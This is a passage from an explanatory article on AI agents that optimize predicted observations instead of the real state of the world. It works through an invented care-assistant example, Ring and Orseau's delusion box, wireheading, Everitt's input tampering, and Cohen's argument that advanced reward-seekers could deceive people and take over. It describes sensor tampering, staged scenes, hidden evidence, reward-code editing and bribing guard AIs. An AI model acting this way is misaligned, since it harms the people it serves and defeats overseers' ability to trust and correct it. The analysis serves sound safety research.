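# Optimizing predicted observations of a value instead of the value itself

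## How observations come to stand in for what people value

An AI system that plans ahead needs a rule for scoring the futures it predicts. Often the rule scores predicted observations, such as what a camera would show, what a meter would register, or how a person would rate the result. The people who deploy the system care about the condition of the world behind those observations. Usually the observations match that condition so closely that nobody has reason to distinguish the two. But when an available action can change the observations without changing the condition, a search for high scores may find plans that improve only the observations.

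Researchers have treated this as an open problem for about a decade. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, listed it as "generalizable environmental goals" when it announced a research agenda in *New paper* (2016). The question was how to build systems that robustly pursue goals defined over the state of the environment rather than directly over their own sensory data.

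### State, observation and belief

Suppose an AI care assistant looks after an elderly resident in her home and has a camera in her living room. The *state* is how the world actually is at a given time, whether or not anything records it. It includes whether she has eaten, whether she is in pain, and where the chairs stand. An *observation* is what a sensor, a log or a human judge receives from the state. Here it is a single verdict, "well" or "not well", which software computes from the camera's picture. The *observation function* is the relation that determines which observation a state produces. In this example, the verdict is "well" with probability 0.95 when the resident is well and 0.20 when she is not, since someone who has fainted in an armchair can look asleep.

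*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the standard formal treatment. It defines the observation function $O(s', a, o)$ as the probability of observation $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The function includes the action because a robot can act to see better, for instance by looking for a landmark, but it applies equally to an action that covers the lens. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) makes this possibility explicit by giving the observation function its own parameter, $o = O(s; \theta)$, which the agent's actions may change. Some changes are harmless, as when a robot turns its head and the camera on it shows a different wall. A change is *sensor tampering* when it takes the relation between state and observation outside the range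 the designers intended.

In a model of the household, the resident's wellbeing is a *latent variable*, a quantity that the model infers from observations, such as the camera's images, and never observes directly. Most of what people value is arguably latent in this sense. An AI's *world model* is the part that predicts what will follow from its actions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey by Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), defines it as a predictive model that takes a history of interaction, and optionally a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts how the task-relevant aspects of the environment may evolve. The prediction may consist of pixels, of objects and positions, or of a learned numerical code that has no visual form and need not be turned back into a picture.

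A world model usually compresses its history into a *belief state*, an internal summary of what past observations and actions imply about the present. For Kaelbling and colleagues it is a probability distribution $b$ over states, and each new observation updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\,\sum_s T(s, a, s')\,b(s)}{P(o \mid a, b)}$$

Here $T(s, a, s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action, the factor $O$ weights it by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the model predicts that after a morning of ordinary care the resident is well with probability 0.90, and the camera then reads "not well". The probability that she is well and the camera gives this reading is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the probability that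 she is unwell and it gives this reading is 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08. The updated probability that she is well is therefore 0.045 / 0.125, or 0.36. A "well" reading would have raised the probability from 0.90 to about 0.98.

A belief state can also separate situations that look identical. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four squares in which the third is a recognisable goal and the other three look alike. A robot's moves go in the intended direction nine times in ten and in the opposite direction otherwise. Suppose the robot starts with equal belief in the three plain squares, moves east and does not see the goal. It then assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 to the first, second and fourth squares.

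### The planning loop and its two possible objectives

A planner proposes a candidate plan, the world model predicts the result, and an *evaluator* scores it. The evaluator is whatever turns observations into a score, whether a reward program, a learned reward model or a person. The planner repeats this for many candidates and selects the best. Robots generally carry out the first part of the chosen plan, then plan again from new observations. A planner can also use earlier scores to propose candidates similar to those that scored well. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, describes how a planner called PlaNet samples action sequences, fits a bell curve to those with high predicted return, and samples again from that curve.

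*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined system, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. A predictor takes the camera's stream and a possible sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show. People judge the predicted footage, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and a search looks for actions whose predicted footage people would approve of. People judge the footage rather than the actions because many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow.

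Such a loop can optimize either of two quantities. For a plan $\pi$ and a belief state $b$, the observation-based and the state-based objective are

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \sum_o P(o \mid b, \pi)\,R(o)$$

$$J_{\text{state}}(\pi) = \sum_s P(s \mid b, \pi)\,V(s)$$

where $R(o)$ is the evaluator's score for an observation and $V(s)$ is the value that people place on a state. One equation connects them:

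$$P(o \mid b, \pi) = \sum_s P(o \mid s, \pi)\,P(s \mid b, \pi)$$

A planner that predicts observations by way of states therefore computes the state probabilities along the way.

If no plan can affect how states produce observations, then $P(o \mid s, \pi)$ is the same for every plan, and the observation-based objective is only a noisy version of the state-based one. Give a "well" reading a score of 1 and a "not well" reading 0. If the care assistant leaves its camera alone, a plan's expected score is 0.20 + 0.75 × P(well), which increases with the probability that the resident is well. The two objectives then rank all plans identically, even though the camera is imperfect. The observation-based ranking becomes unreliable when the plan itself changes $P(o \mid s, \pi)$.

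### Why designers score observations

In a simulated world, a designer can define an objective directly in terms of the world's state. Everitt and colleagues use a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds, and the reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. The program running the grid stores those numbers in memory. In a real house, no variable stores the resident's wellbeing, so the reward has to be based on observations of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish the intended reward, which encourages the task, from the observed reward, which the agent receives.

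Training makes it hard to avoid relying on observations, because a learning algorithm adjusts a model by comparing its output with recorded ratings, rewards and sensor readings. The essay *environmental goals* illustrates this with an agent whose designers want it to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives video of the room and a signal from a person who presses a button on seeing an apricot there. As long as only a real apricot gets the button pressed, the agent can obtain the signal only by delivering the apricot, so the training data gives it no reason not to aim for the signal, which is the easier target.

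Designers could pay for better labels, for example by having a nurse visit the resident every day and write down how the resident is. The nurse's report would still be an observation, though a much better one than the camera's, and each label would cost far more. A harder limit, which Christiano and colleagues point out, is that people can reliably label the true state only in situations simple enough for them to be confident about what happened. Their labels would often be wrong when a plan is too sophisticated for them to tell whether the diamond is safe or merely looks safe, and correct labels matter most in those cases.

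In robotics, too, observations stand in for goals because they are convenient. *Grounded World Model* (2026) describes earlier planners that take a photograph as the goal and minimize the distance between an encoding of the predicted future and an encoding of the photograph. A survey by Wang and colleagues describes a simulator, GE-Sim 2.0, in which a learned judge scores generated footage against the task instruction, so nobody has to inspect the footage by hand. The survey also lists a corresponding failure of learned scores in general, in which the policy (the rule by which a system chooses its actions) comes to satisfy the score and not the task.

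### Three plans for one resident

The following case and its numbers are invented. The care assistant compares three plans for the afternoon. *Honest care* means cooking, giving medicine and calling a doctor if necessary. *Dressing up the scene* means propping the resident in her chair with a blanket, a book and good light. This is a *staged appearance*, a scene arranged in front of a working sensor to look as if the goal had been reached. *Replaying old footage* means feeding the camera's software a recording of a good day. This is sensor tampering, and its limiting case is the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent replace its observations with any it chooses.

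| Plan | Resident is well | "Well" reading if she is well | "Well" reading if she is not | Predicted "well" reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest care | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.875 |
| Dressing up the scene | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.932 |
| Replaying old footage | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.990 |

The last column is calculated from the others. For honest care it is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.875, and for dressing up the scene it is 0.40 × 0.98 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.932. The replay gives 0.99 whatever happens to the resident. The observation-based objective, which scores a "well" reading as 1, ranks the replay first, the dressed-up scene second and honest care last. The state-based objective ranks them in the opposite order because it scores a well resident as 1.

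The world model correctly predicts both the readings and the resident's condition, so training it on more data would not help. It also represents how reliable a "well" reading is under each plan. When the reading is "well", the probability that the resident is well is 0.98 under honest care, 0.42 after the scene has been staged, and 0.30 during the replay. The calculation that ranks the plans already includes, as intermediate steps, the figures that would reverse the ranking.

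That distinguishes the case from a more ordinary weakness of planners that judge actions by predicted images. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested a model that generates robot actions together with images of their expected results, on simulated household tasks. At each of 48 decision points, they sampled 16 candidate actions and executed every one to see the outcome. Random choice would have succeeded 68.9% of the time and a perfect chooser 79.2%. A vision-language model that judged progress from the predicted image picked successful candidates at 66.7% of the points, and a measure of image similarity did so at 68.8%. The evidence is thin, since only six of the 48 points offered both successes and failures to choose between. Still, neither method beat random choice, even though nobody had tampered with anything. Either the predicted images didn't show the difference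 between success and failure, or the scores missed it. Better images and better scores could fix that problem, but in the care assistant's case they would only help the assistant predict more accurately which deception would look best.

### What a wider search turns up

The more plans a planner considers, the more likely it is to consider one like the replay. Suppose that one candidate in a thousand is misleading and outscores every honest candidate. A planner that draws N candidates independently draws at least one misleading candidate with probability 1 − 0.999^N. This is about 1% for ten candidates, 10% for a hundred, 63% for a thousand and more than 99.99% for ten thousand. Since the planner selects the top scorer, it chooses a misleading plan whenever it draws one. The objective and the world model are the same in each case, but a test with a hundred candidates would probably not reveal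 the problem.

Theorists have studied the same selection effect in best-of-N sampling, in which a language model generates N answers and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that a larger N can make it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) bounds the resulting loss, and one term of the bound captures how the system more often selects outputs on which the learned and true rewards disagree as N grows.

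More search does not always hurt, however. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four courses that true reward can take as optimization strengthens: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, trace the long-run outcome to the extreme high scores. With many candidates the winner comes from whichever group, correct or incorrect answers, has the heavier upper tail, and the group averages hardly matter. If scores follow bell curves, and correct answers have the higher mean $\mu_c$ while incorrect answers have the larger spread $\sigma_w$, accuracy first improves and later collapses. The best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

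$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If the means are one unit apart, the crossover comes at about 7 candidates when the spreads differ by 0.5 and at about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. The theory assumes independent draws, so a planner like PlaNet, which resamples around its own high-scoring candidates, might well reach the tail sooner.

The household example is constructed so that misleading plans get the highest predicted scores. If the assistant leaves the camera and the scene alone, the predicted score cannot exceed 0.95, however good the care is. Perfect care would beat the dressed-up scene at 0.932 but lose to the replay at 0.99. An assistant without access to the video feed cannot find the replay, and *environmental goals* makes the corresponding point about capability, that a wider range of actions brings more ways to produce the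 same percept. Once the assistant can reach the feed, a longer search among all plans is increasingly likely to find one that scores above 0.95, which no honest plan can do.

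## Agents that can choose their own inputs

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, introduced the delusion box and asked which kinds of agent would use one.

In a 2005 book cited in Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Marcus Hutter discussed the possibility that an advanced AI rewarded by people might get more reward by manipulating or threatening them. He included AIXI, his mathematical model of an ideally intelligent reward-seeking agent. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) argued more generally that reinforcement learning in the real world can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. Hibbard found the same flaw in his own 2001 proposal to reward an AI for the happiness it recognised in people's faces, voices and body language. Such an AI might alter people so that they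 expressed more happiness.

Researchers call it *wireheading* when an agent manipulates the apparatus that measures its reward and neglects what the reward is meant to encourage. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) traces the term to experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively and ignored natural rewards such as food. In Larry Niven's science fiction, including the 1969 story "Death by Ecstasy", a wirehead is a person with a similar implant. According to WordDisk's *Wirehead (science fiction)*, Niven's wireheads usually die from neglecting their basic needs.

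### The construction

Ring and Orseau's agents are variations on AIXI. The agent keeps a history $h$ of its actions and observations. It considers every computer program that could be generating those observations, gives each a prior weight, and discards any program that contradicts the history. The combined weight of the remaining programs is $\rho(h)$. In AIXI, a program $q$ of length $|q|$ bits has weight $2^{-|q|}$, so simpler explanations count for more. No real computer could carry out this procedure. Ring and Orseau use it because only an uncomputable agent can be guaranteed to find the best strategy, and such an agent is useful for studying the limits of agents that could exist.

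A utility function $u$ gives every history a value, and a horizon function $w(t,k)$ specifies how much the utility at step $k$ counts when the agent chooses at step $t$. The agent takes the action $a$ with the highest value, where

$$v_t(ha) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_a v_t(ha)$$

The first line averages over the observations that might follow an action. The second adds the current step's utility to the value of the best next action. Two agents of this form can differ only in $u$ and $w$.

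The environment has two parts. An inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the delusion box applies a function $d_t$ to it, so that the agent receives

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The agent writes the program for $d_t$ as part of its action, and the rest of the action goes to the inner environment. At first, the box passes every observation through unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that its actions have these two parts. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to raise its estimated probability of having a box, $P(DB)$, as high as each argument requires, so they do not show how readily an agent would discover one.

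They then compare four agents.

| Agent | Utility of a history | Steps that count | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | The next $m$, equally | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | All, each worth half the one before | Produces observations that satisfy the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted its input correctly, otherwise 0 | The next $m$, equally | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
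| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | Only the step $m$ ahead | Does not use it consistently |

The name "goal-seeking" can mislead, because that agent's goal is a condition on its observations, $g(o_1, \dots, o_{|h|})$, and convincingly forged observations satisfy it completely. Hibbard responded by defining utility over a model of the environment that the agent infers from its history.

### When using the box pays

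For the reward-seeking agent, the reward is part of the observation. If a box exists, programming it to output a reward of 1 secures the maximum, so the value of trying is at least $P(DB)$ per step. Suppose that without the box the agent would earn an average reward of $\bar r$ in a world that contains one. In a world without a box, Ring and Orseau generously allow honest behaviour the maximum reward of 1. The value of leaving the box alone is then at most

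$$P(DB)\,\bar r + (1 - P(DB)) = 1 - P(DB)(1 - \bar r)$$

The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when $P(DB)$ exceeds this quantity, which rearranges to

$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

With $\bar r = 0.5$ the threshold is two thirds. For the care assistant, whose honest care earns 0.875, it would be about 0.89. An agent that already does well must be more confident that the box exists before this argument applies. It may well switch earlier, however, because the calculation favours honesty. If honest work earned 0.5 whether or not a box existed, the box would be worth using once the probability that it exists passed one half.

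The goal-seeking agent loses half the value of its goal with every step of delay. Let $n$ be the length of the shortest series of fake observations that would satisfy the goal, and $l$ the number of real actions needed to achieve it. Faking is worth at least $P(DB)\,2^{-n}$ and honest work at most $2^{-l}$, so the agent uses the box no later than when

$$P(DB) > 2^{\,n-l}$$

If the fake takes 3 observations and the real task takes 10 actions, the threshold is $2^{-7}$, or 1/128. If the real task takes 20 actions, the threshold falls to 1/131,072. The longer the real task, the less evidence of a shortcut the agent needs. These figures depend heavily on the steep discount, which halves the value with each step of delay. If each step reduced the value by only 1%, the threshold for 3 observations against 10 actions would be $0.99^7$, about 0.93, and the agent would have to be nearly certain.

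The argument is that the prediction-seeking agent learns that it has a box before it learns what lies behind it. A wrong prediction eliminates at least half the remaining weight of possible environments, so the agent makes roughly $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ mistakes before it settles on the true environment $q$. Suppose, for illustration, that all the environments containing a box have a combined weight of $2^{-10}$, while the true environment has a weight of $2^{-40}$. The agent then needs about 10 mistakes to conclude that it has a box, but would need about 40 to learn what lies behind it. Once environments with a box make up more than half the remaining weight, the agent programs a predictable sequence and stops making mistakes, so it never learns what lies behind the box.

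The knowledge-seeking agent tries to make $\rho(h)$ as small as possible by ruling out as many candidate environments as it can. It learns nothing about the inner environment from observations it has programmed itself. With the same invented numbers, those observations could never bring $\rho(h)$ below $2^{-10}$, while real observations could bring it towards $2^{-40}$. Ring and Orseau make this argument for the version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

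That recommendation is hard to accept. A knowledge-seeking care assistant would leave its camera alone, but its utility has no term for the resident's wellbeing, and it might learn more from a fall than from a quiet afternoon. Some knowledge-seeking agents can also get stuck on noise. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, tested three of them in a small simulated maze that contained a source of noise. Two, like Ring and Orseau's, sought inputs with high entropy, which are hard to predict. Both fixated on the noise, which is always unpredictable, and did not explore. The third used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs, and it explored normally. Ring and Orseau's environments are deterministic programs, so this problem does not arise in their analysis.

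### Staying alive to collect the reward

A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can overwrite its reward and still receive information about the world, because these are separate parts of its observation. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they lose that information. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker's behaviour to human drug use, with the difference that this agent keeps its ability to reason and to receive information.

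The difference starts to matter once something can harm the agent, since the agents so far risked nothing by using the box. In a second stage of the analysis, Ring and Orseau put the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it. They also define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step where its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

In a simple case, the environment can leave the reward-seeking agent as it is or replace it with a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and makes the box output zero. Information about the true reward still reaches the agent through the unaltered part of its observations. An optimal agent that knows its environment sets its reward to 1 while its code is intact, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton replaces it. The survival agent's utility function has the same values, so the two agents choose the same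 actions. Each additional step with its code intact brings the maximum faked reward, so the reward-seeking agent tries to survive, whereas Niven's wirehead starves.

The goal-seeking agent cannot watch for threats while the box is replacing its observations, so it might look for a safe state before using the box. Ring and Orseau suggest that it could reach one by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. It might also pursue the real goal if that is less dangerous. The prediction-seeking agent has a similar problem, because it makes prediction errors when it looks at the world. The knowledge-seeking agent must also protect its code, but surviving does not guarantee that it will learn anything new.

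Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs, though they give proofs where they can. This caution is especially appropriate for the survival result, because the derivation covers only an optimal, fully informed agent and two possible programs. Its extension to real reinforcement learners "under reasonable circumstances" is a conjecture.

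It also depends on whether the agent can represent its own machinery. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* raises the possibility that a wireheading reward maximizer could never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its hardware. That objection applies to AIXI as Hutter defined it, since AIXI computes from outside its environment. It does not apply to Ring and Orseau's mortal agents, which are defined as observing their own code.

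### A wireheading agent in a web browser

Five years later, Aslanides built a small wireheading demonstration in AIXIjs, the software that accompanied his thesis. AIXIjs runs simplified versions of AIXI and related agents in a web browser. In the demonstration, an agent explores a grid in search of a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile lets the agent modify its own sensors, after which every observation carries the largest reward the software can handle, about $10^{16}$.

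The agent plans six steps ahead. It searches for the dispenser normally until the self-modification tile is within six steps, then goes straight to the tile. Afterwards every action brings the maximum reward, and the agent does nothing useful. Aslanides designed the demonstration to illustrate the theory and does not present it as a test. He supplied the tile and made its payoff much larger than any other on the grid, and the planner could evidently predict that payoff as soon as the tile was in range. The short planning horizon only delayed the wireheading until the agent wandered close enough to the tile.

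### Whether an agent would find the shortcut by itself

Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent believed in the box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a capable agent would arrive at such a belief itself. They analyse an idealized agent that learns about its goal from its observations, and find that it can never separate the message from what the message refers to. If people send a large reward to indicate that they are satisfied with something, the agent may conclude that they were satisfied because the reward was sent, and no observation could refute this.

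Cohen explained the reasoning with a thought experiment in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera points at the display, software reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives it as reward. Two models explain everything the agent has seen so far. In the *distal* model, reward equals the number on the box, while in the *proximal* model it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. An agent that then maximizes reward under the proximal model has reason to secure permanent control of what the camera sees and to stop anyone from interfering.

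The magic box's number is correct by assumption, so an agent that acted on the distal model would try to make the world better. The problem is therefore more than a badly chosen goal. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that describing the goal more carefully would solve the problem. Any reward has to reach the agent through some physical process, and the agent can intervene in that process.

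The conclusion needs six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes account of the value of information.
3. It does not begin by regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments that distinguish the two models cost it little.
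5. Its range of actions is rich enough that some course of action would let it take over and control its reward.
6. It can beat weaker opponents, including people who try to stop it, at any game that it is possible to win.

If all six assumptions hold, the outcome is very bad for people, because the agent would put all available energy into protecting its reward, and people need some of that energy to grow food. Writing for The Decoder in 2022, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's continued survival. Cohen was more guarded in the interview, saying that the argument moves uncertainty about the future into the assumptions, each of which can fail.

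The assumption about plausibility fails for a chess program. "I am rewarded for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than the proximal one, which includes the planet Earth, a computer and a process on it that registers wins. A rational agent would spend no time testing the proximal hypothesis, and it is hard to see how moving pawns could test it. But an agent that does general work in the world already has to model cameras and computers, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity.

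The interviewers suggested that designers might make the proximal model implausible by covering the camera during training and telling the agent that the resulting rewards do not count. Cohen replied that the agent would have to receive that instruction as a signal too. If people press a button to mark a false reward, the proximal model becomes "reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button", which still fits all the data. He said that many such additions might make the proximal model complicated enough for an agent to ignore, and that he would like to see people investigate this.

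Whether an experiment is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose that a test uses up one unit of reward, that the agent gives the proximal model a probability of 1%, and that intervening would add 0.1 to the reward at every later step if that model were true. The expected gain is 0.001 per step, so the test is worthwhile only if the agent cares about more than a thousand future steps. An agent that cares about the next million steps expects to gain about 1,000 units, while one that cares about only the next five expects to gain 0.005 and has no reason to run the test. This illustrates why Cohen exempts sufficiently short-sighted agents from his conclusion.

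Another objection is that an agent could settle for something much less drastic, such as overwriting the place in memory that holds its reward. Cohen answers that people would notice and switch the agent off, so overwriting the memory would be a poor way to collect reward over the long term. For the same reason, he doubts that the argument applies to agents too weak to take over. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent that expected to tamper with its reward one day would have reason to preserve itself and deceive people until it had a workable plan for taking over. Good behaviour before that point would then be weak evidence about what the agent would do later, which makes the claim difficult to test on less capable systems.

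The takeover assumptions are the most speculative. One interviewer remarked that large groups of people have tried and failed to take over the world. Cohen agreed that it is hard, but he was sceptical that other AI systems could guard against a takeover. A very advanced agent could offer the guards maximum reward for as long as they left it alone, and they would have no reason to refuse. But this works only on guards that would tamper with their own rewards if they could. A guard that did not satisfy one of the earlier assumptions, for instance because it assigned almost no credence to the proximal model, would gain nothing from the offer.

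Critics also dispute whether training with rewards produces agents that pursue reward at all. Even an agent that does can, in some circumstances, have no incentive to intervene in the outside world. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes an idealized agent whose world model eventually reflects the fact that such intervention has no effect on its reward. The agent learns to earn reward at least as well as a human mentor and relies on the mentor less and less. The claim about its world model depends on a formal assumption, which the paper investigates empirically, and no real computer could run the agent exactly as defined.

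## Tampered sensors and staged scenes

A delusion box would give an agent complete control over its observations. Real agents usually have only partial control, for instance over a lens within reach or a file that the evaluator will read later. Everitt and colleagues analyse this situation and call the resulting failure RF-input tampering (RF stands for reward function), or *input tampering* for short. The term covers both doctoring a camera and staging a scene in front of an intact one.

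### Two paths from action to reward

In their model, the agent's actions can change the parameter $\Theta$ of the observation function. At each step $t$, the agent and the reward function both receive

$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

and neither sees the state $S_t$ directly. For a camera, $\Theta_t$ might record where the lens points or whether something covers part of it. Input tampering means pushing $\Theta_t$ outside its intended range.

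An action can therefore raise the next reward in two ways:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

On the upper path, the agent pushes a diamond into the goal area, the camera shows it there, and the reward goes up. On the lower path, the agent changes the camera so that it shows a diamond, and the reward goes up by the same amount. A reward function that depends only on the latest image cannot distinguish the two.

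The arrows come from a causal influence diagram, a graph of which variables directly affect which others. Everitt and colleagues use such diagrams to find an agent's *instrumental goals*. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. Influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. $\Theta_2$ lies on such a path.

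An arrow from action to sensor in the diagram means only that the action can affect the sensor. For a particular robot whose camera hangs out of reach, the effect might be zero. So the formal claim is that a standard reinforcement learning agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its inputs. But if no path runs from the agent's decisions through $\Theta$ to the reward, tampering cannot be an instrumental goal, however capable the agent is.

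### Fake diamonds on the lens

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the lower path with a variant of their grid of rocks and diamonds. The original reward function used the true positions. In the variant, the agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the most recent observation of the goal area.

Two tiles elsewhere in the grid change what the agent sees. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond to the view of one of the four visible tiles, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. The fakes behave like pictures taped to parts of the camera lens, so they follow the agent as it moves. If the agent tries to add a fifth, all of them disappear.

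The grid contains one real diamond, and the honest solution is short. The agent steps up once, then right until the diamond is in the goal area. But it gets the most observed reward by returning to the fake-diamond tile until all four visible tiles show diamonds and then walking to the goal area, even if it leaves the real diamond where it was.

The detour earns more than honest work only if the episode is long enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest work takes 3 steps and then earns a reward of 1 per step, while covering the lens and reaching the goal area takes 15 steps and then earns 4 per step. Over an episode of $m$ steps, the honest plan earns $m - 3$ and the tampering plan earns $4(m - 15)$, so tampering earns more when the episode is longer than 19 steps. A developer who tested an optimal agent in 15-step episodes would see it deliver the diamond every time. In 100-step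 episodes, the same agent would cover its lens, because that earns 340 and honest work earns 97.

### Why a photograph counts as tampering

The agent could instead leave its camera lens alone and hold a photograph of a diamond in front of it. The camera would still show whatever is in front of it. If tampering meant changing how the image depends on the complete state of the world, using the photograph would not count as tampering, because the photograph is part of that state.

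For this reason, Everitt and colleagues define tampering by the link between the observation and the *task-relevant* features of the state. They describe this link, "somewhat loosely", as the effect that intervening on a feature would have on what the reward function later receives. The link is intact if removing a diamond from the goal area changes the camera's image, but it is broken if the camera is pointed at a photograph, because the image then stays the same when the diamond is removed.

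The same test applies to the care assistant. Under honest care, making an unwell resident well raises the probability of a "well" reading from 0.20 to 0.95, an effect of 0.75. After the assistant stages the scene, the same change raises the probability only from 0.90 to 0.98, an effect of 0.08. During the replay, the effect is zero. Staging the scene therefore removes nearly as much of the link between the resident's health and the reading as the replay does, although an engineer who inspected the camera afterwards would find nothing wrong with it.

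A drawback of the definition is that somebody has to specify which features are relevant and how much variation is acceptable. For example, a cushion can make the resident more comfortable and also make her look healthier than she is. Whether the assistant is tampering when it fetches one depends on what its designers intended, which can't be derived from the formula.

The link between the world and the bits the sensors deliver is also hard to inspect. A reward function is a program that takes a string of bits, so a developer can run it on any input and look at the result. To test the link in the same way, the developer would have to put the world into one condition after another and see what the sensors deliver, and nobody would want to make a resident unwell to do that.

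### Four routes to a false score

An agent can intervene at several points between the state and the score.

| Route | What the agent changes | What the care assistant might do | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the sensor | The camera, clock or signal | Replay old footage | The observation no longer follows the resident's condition |
| Staging the scene | What the sensor is looking at | Prop her up with a blanket and a book | The observation follows her condition only weakly |
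| Hiding evidence | What comes within the sensor's range | Keep her out of the room on bad days | Bad conditions leave no trace in the observation |
| Editing the scoring program | How observations become a score | Rewrite the rule so that "not well" scores 1 | The observation is accurate but the score ignores it |

Hiding evidence by letting the camera record only on the resident's good days deceives the evaluator even though every picture is accurate. This still counts as input tampering, because a change in the resident's health no longer changes what the evaluator receives.

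Everitt and colleagues classify editing the scoring program separately, as tampering with the reward function. One of their examples involves a real bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player execute arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use it to set its own score. In a hypothetical example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write itself an update whose reward function always returns the maximum. The two failures need different defences, because a second camera does not stop an agent from rewriting the program, and a locked program can still receive a photograph instead of the real scene.

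An agent can also collect undeserved reward without tampering or staging a scene. If a correctly functioning program gives a high score to a state that the designers overlooked, the agent can enter that state. The sensors then report the state accurately, and the mistake is in the designers' idea of what to reward.

### When the agent needs the same sensor

An agent that covers its own lens with pictures can no longer see what is behind them. The diagram shows this drawback as another path, $O_t \to A_t \to R_{t+1}$, in which the observation informs the agent's next action and the action affects later reward. An agent that shares its evaluator's sensors therefore has some reason to keep them accurate. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent faced the same trade-off because it could not watch for threats while its delusion box was running.

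Giving the evaluator its own sensor removes this restraint. The agent can then falsify the evaluator's view and still work from an accurate one. Its net incentive to tamper is therefore stronger, although designers might expect a separate, independent camera to be safer.

Sharing a sensor between the agent and the reward function gives little protection against tampering. In the diamond grid, both receive the same observation, and covering the lens still brings the most reward. The agent needs to see to find its way around, but once it knows where the goal area is, it has little left to look for. A shared sensor protects the observations only while the agent's future reward depends on seeing clearly, and that may stop being true when the agent has reached a safe place and has nothing else to do.

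Agents that work on computers mostly have sensors separate from those used to grade them. A coding agent reads files and error messages as it works, while the program that grades it may check only the final files. The agent can arrange those files to pass the check and still have accurate information about what it has and has not done.

### A hand between the camera and the object

Real systems have been producing false appearances for some years, but not always for the same reason. A system that does this might have a *goal about observations*. It would then fake a result whenever that was easier than doing the work honestly, and if one way of producing the desired reading failed, it would look for another. Alternatively, it might have only a *learned exploit*, a particular behaviour that scored well in training, without any aim of deceiving the evaluator. A goal about observations is more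 worrying because closing one loophole would not remove it.

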